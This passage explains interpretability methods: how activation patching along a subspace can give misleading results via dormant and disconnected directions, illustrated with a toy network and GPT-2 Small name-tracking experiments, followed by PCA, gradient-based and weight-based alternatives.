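The signal passes through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, so $h_1$ is disconnected. The output would change if $h_2$ changed, but $h_2$ is always zero, so it is dormant.

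We now patch from an input of 5, with activation $(5,0,5)$, into an input of 1, with activation $(1,0,1)$, along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The patch raises $h_1+h_2$ from 1 to 5 and leaves $h_1-h_2$ and $h_3$ unchanged, so the result is $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as for an input of 5, even though $h_3$, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The output changed because the difference in the disconnected unit $h_1$ made the dormant unit $h_2$ nonzero. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would not have changed the output.

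Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and ends with words like "John gave something to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To do so, it keeps track of which name came first. They used DAS to find one direction for this in the MLP of layer 8, which contributes little to the task, and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the next step of the computation. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, where a 100% reduction makes the two names equally likely.

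| What they patched | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP has a large effect, while patching the whole MLP activation has almost none. Most of the effect also disappears when the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output is removed, though removing it shouldn't matter if the model uses the feature there. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to misleading patching results than the inside of an MLP, where in GPT-2 Small at least three quarters of the dimensions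 have no effect on the MLP's output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but say the examples have advanced the field.

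The small network shows why the definition is contentious. The input contributes $+x$ to the output along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$, $-x$ along the perpendicular diagonal, and another $+x$ through $h_3$. One can therefore say that the signal travels through $h_3$, or that it takes three routes, two of which cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles. They consider it real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

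Planes from PCA are fairly safe from this particular problem. Let $v$ be a principal component with variance $\lambda$, and $u$ a dormant direction with variance $\varepsilon$. Since $Sv=\lambda v$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|u^\top v| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/\lambda}.$$

If the dormant direction has a ten-thousandth of the component's variance, its cosine similarity with the component is at most 0.01, while the misleading patch above requires about 0.71. This bound assumes that the analyst ran PCA on the same kind of prompts she patches. DAS has no such protection, because it searches for whatever direction changes the output. Steering can also activate a dormant direction if $\alpha$ is large enough, even when the overlap is small.

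### Features of the activations and features of the model

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that if we analyse a layer's activations in isolation, we are likely to find features of the activations, which help describe how the points are distributed. These may not be the features of the model, which its computations use.

Suppose a network's inputs are the coordinates of points on a spiral, but the network only checks whether each coordinate is positive. Its activations may also lie on a spiral, and a plot coloured by position along it would show it clearly. But the spiral comes from the data, and no later layer uses it.

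A model may also use a direction that the PCA plot does not show. For example, a layer of ten units may compute $x^2$ as a weighted sum of ten bent lines. The next layer reads a single direction out of the ten dimensions, and PCA need not pick out that direction. Here it can be found from the next layer's weights, but this is harder in a large model, where the same units take part in thousands of such computations.

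In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader argued that researchers could in principle notice some of the missing structure from the activations alone. The response was that noticing a structure doesn't show that the model uses it, though a defender of the post agreed that this was "not a knockdown argument".

One proposal is to bring in gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an activation moves slightly. If $g_i$ is the gradient at activation $x_i$, one can average $g_ig_i^\top$ into a matrix $G$ and replace the covariance matrix $S$ in PCA with

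$$S^{1/2}\,G\,S^{1/2}.$$

This ranks directions by variance and sensitivity together. For the earlier example $y=0.1a+10b$, where $a$ and $b$ have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the gradient is $(0.1, 10)$ everywhere. Multiplying each entry by the standard deviation of its variable gives $(1, 10)$, so the leading direction is almost entirely $b$, which ordinary PCA ranked last.

Makelov and colleagues similarly used a gradient to find the direction in the residual stream that most affected the attention patterns of three later heads, without optimising for the model's answer. Patching along this direction reduced the correct name's lead by 111.5%. But gradients only describe the effects of small changes. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of its error can be close to zero even for a feature that is necessary for that answer.

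Weights can show more directly what a later layer is able to read. Feucht and colleagues found their 28 neurons by checking which ones write into the subspace for the sum, and Gurnee and colleagues used the attention weights to show how one curve is rotated relative to another. Apollo Research has tried to split a model's weights into separate mechanisms without analysing activations first. But weights don't show which directions a model's inputs activate. In the three-unit network, for example, the largest output weight belongs to $h_2$, which is zero for every input.
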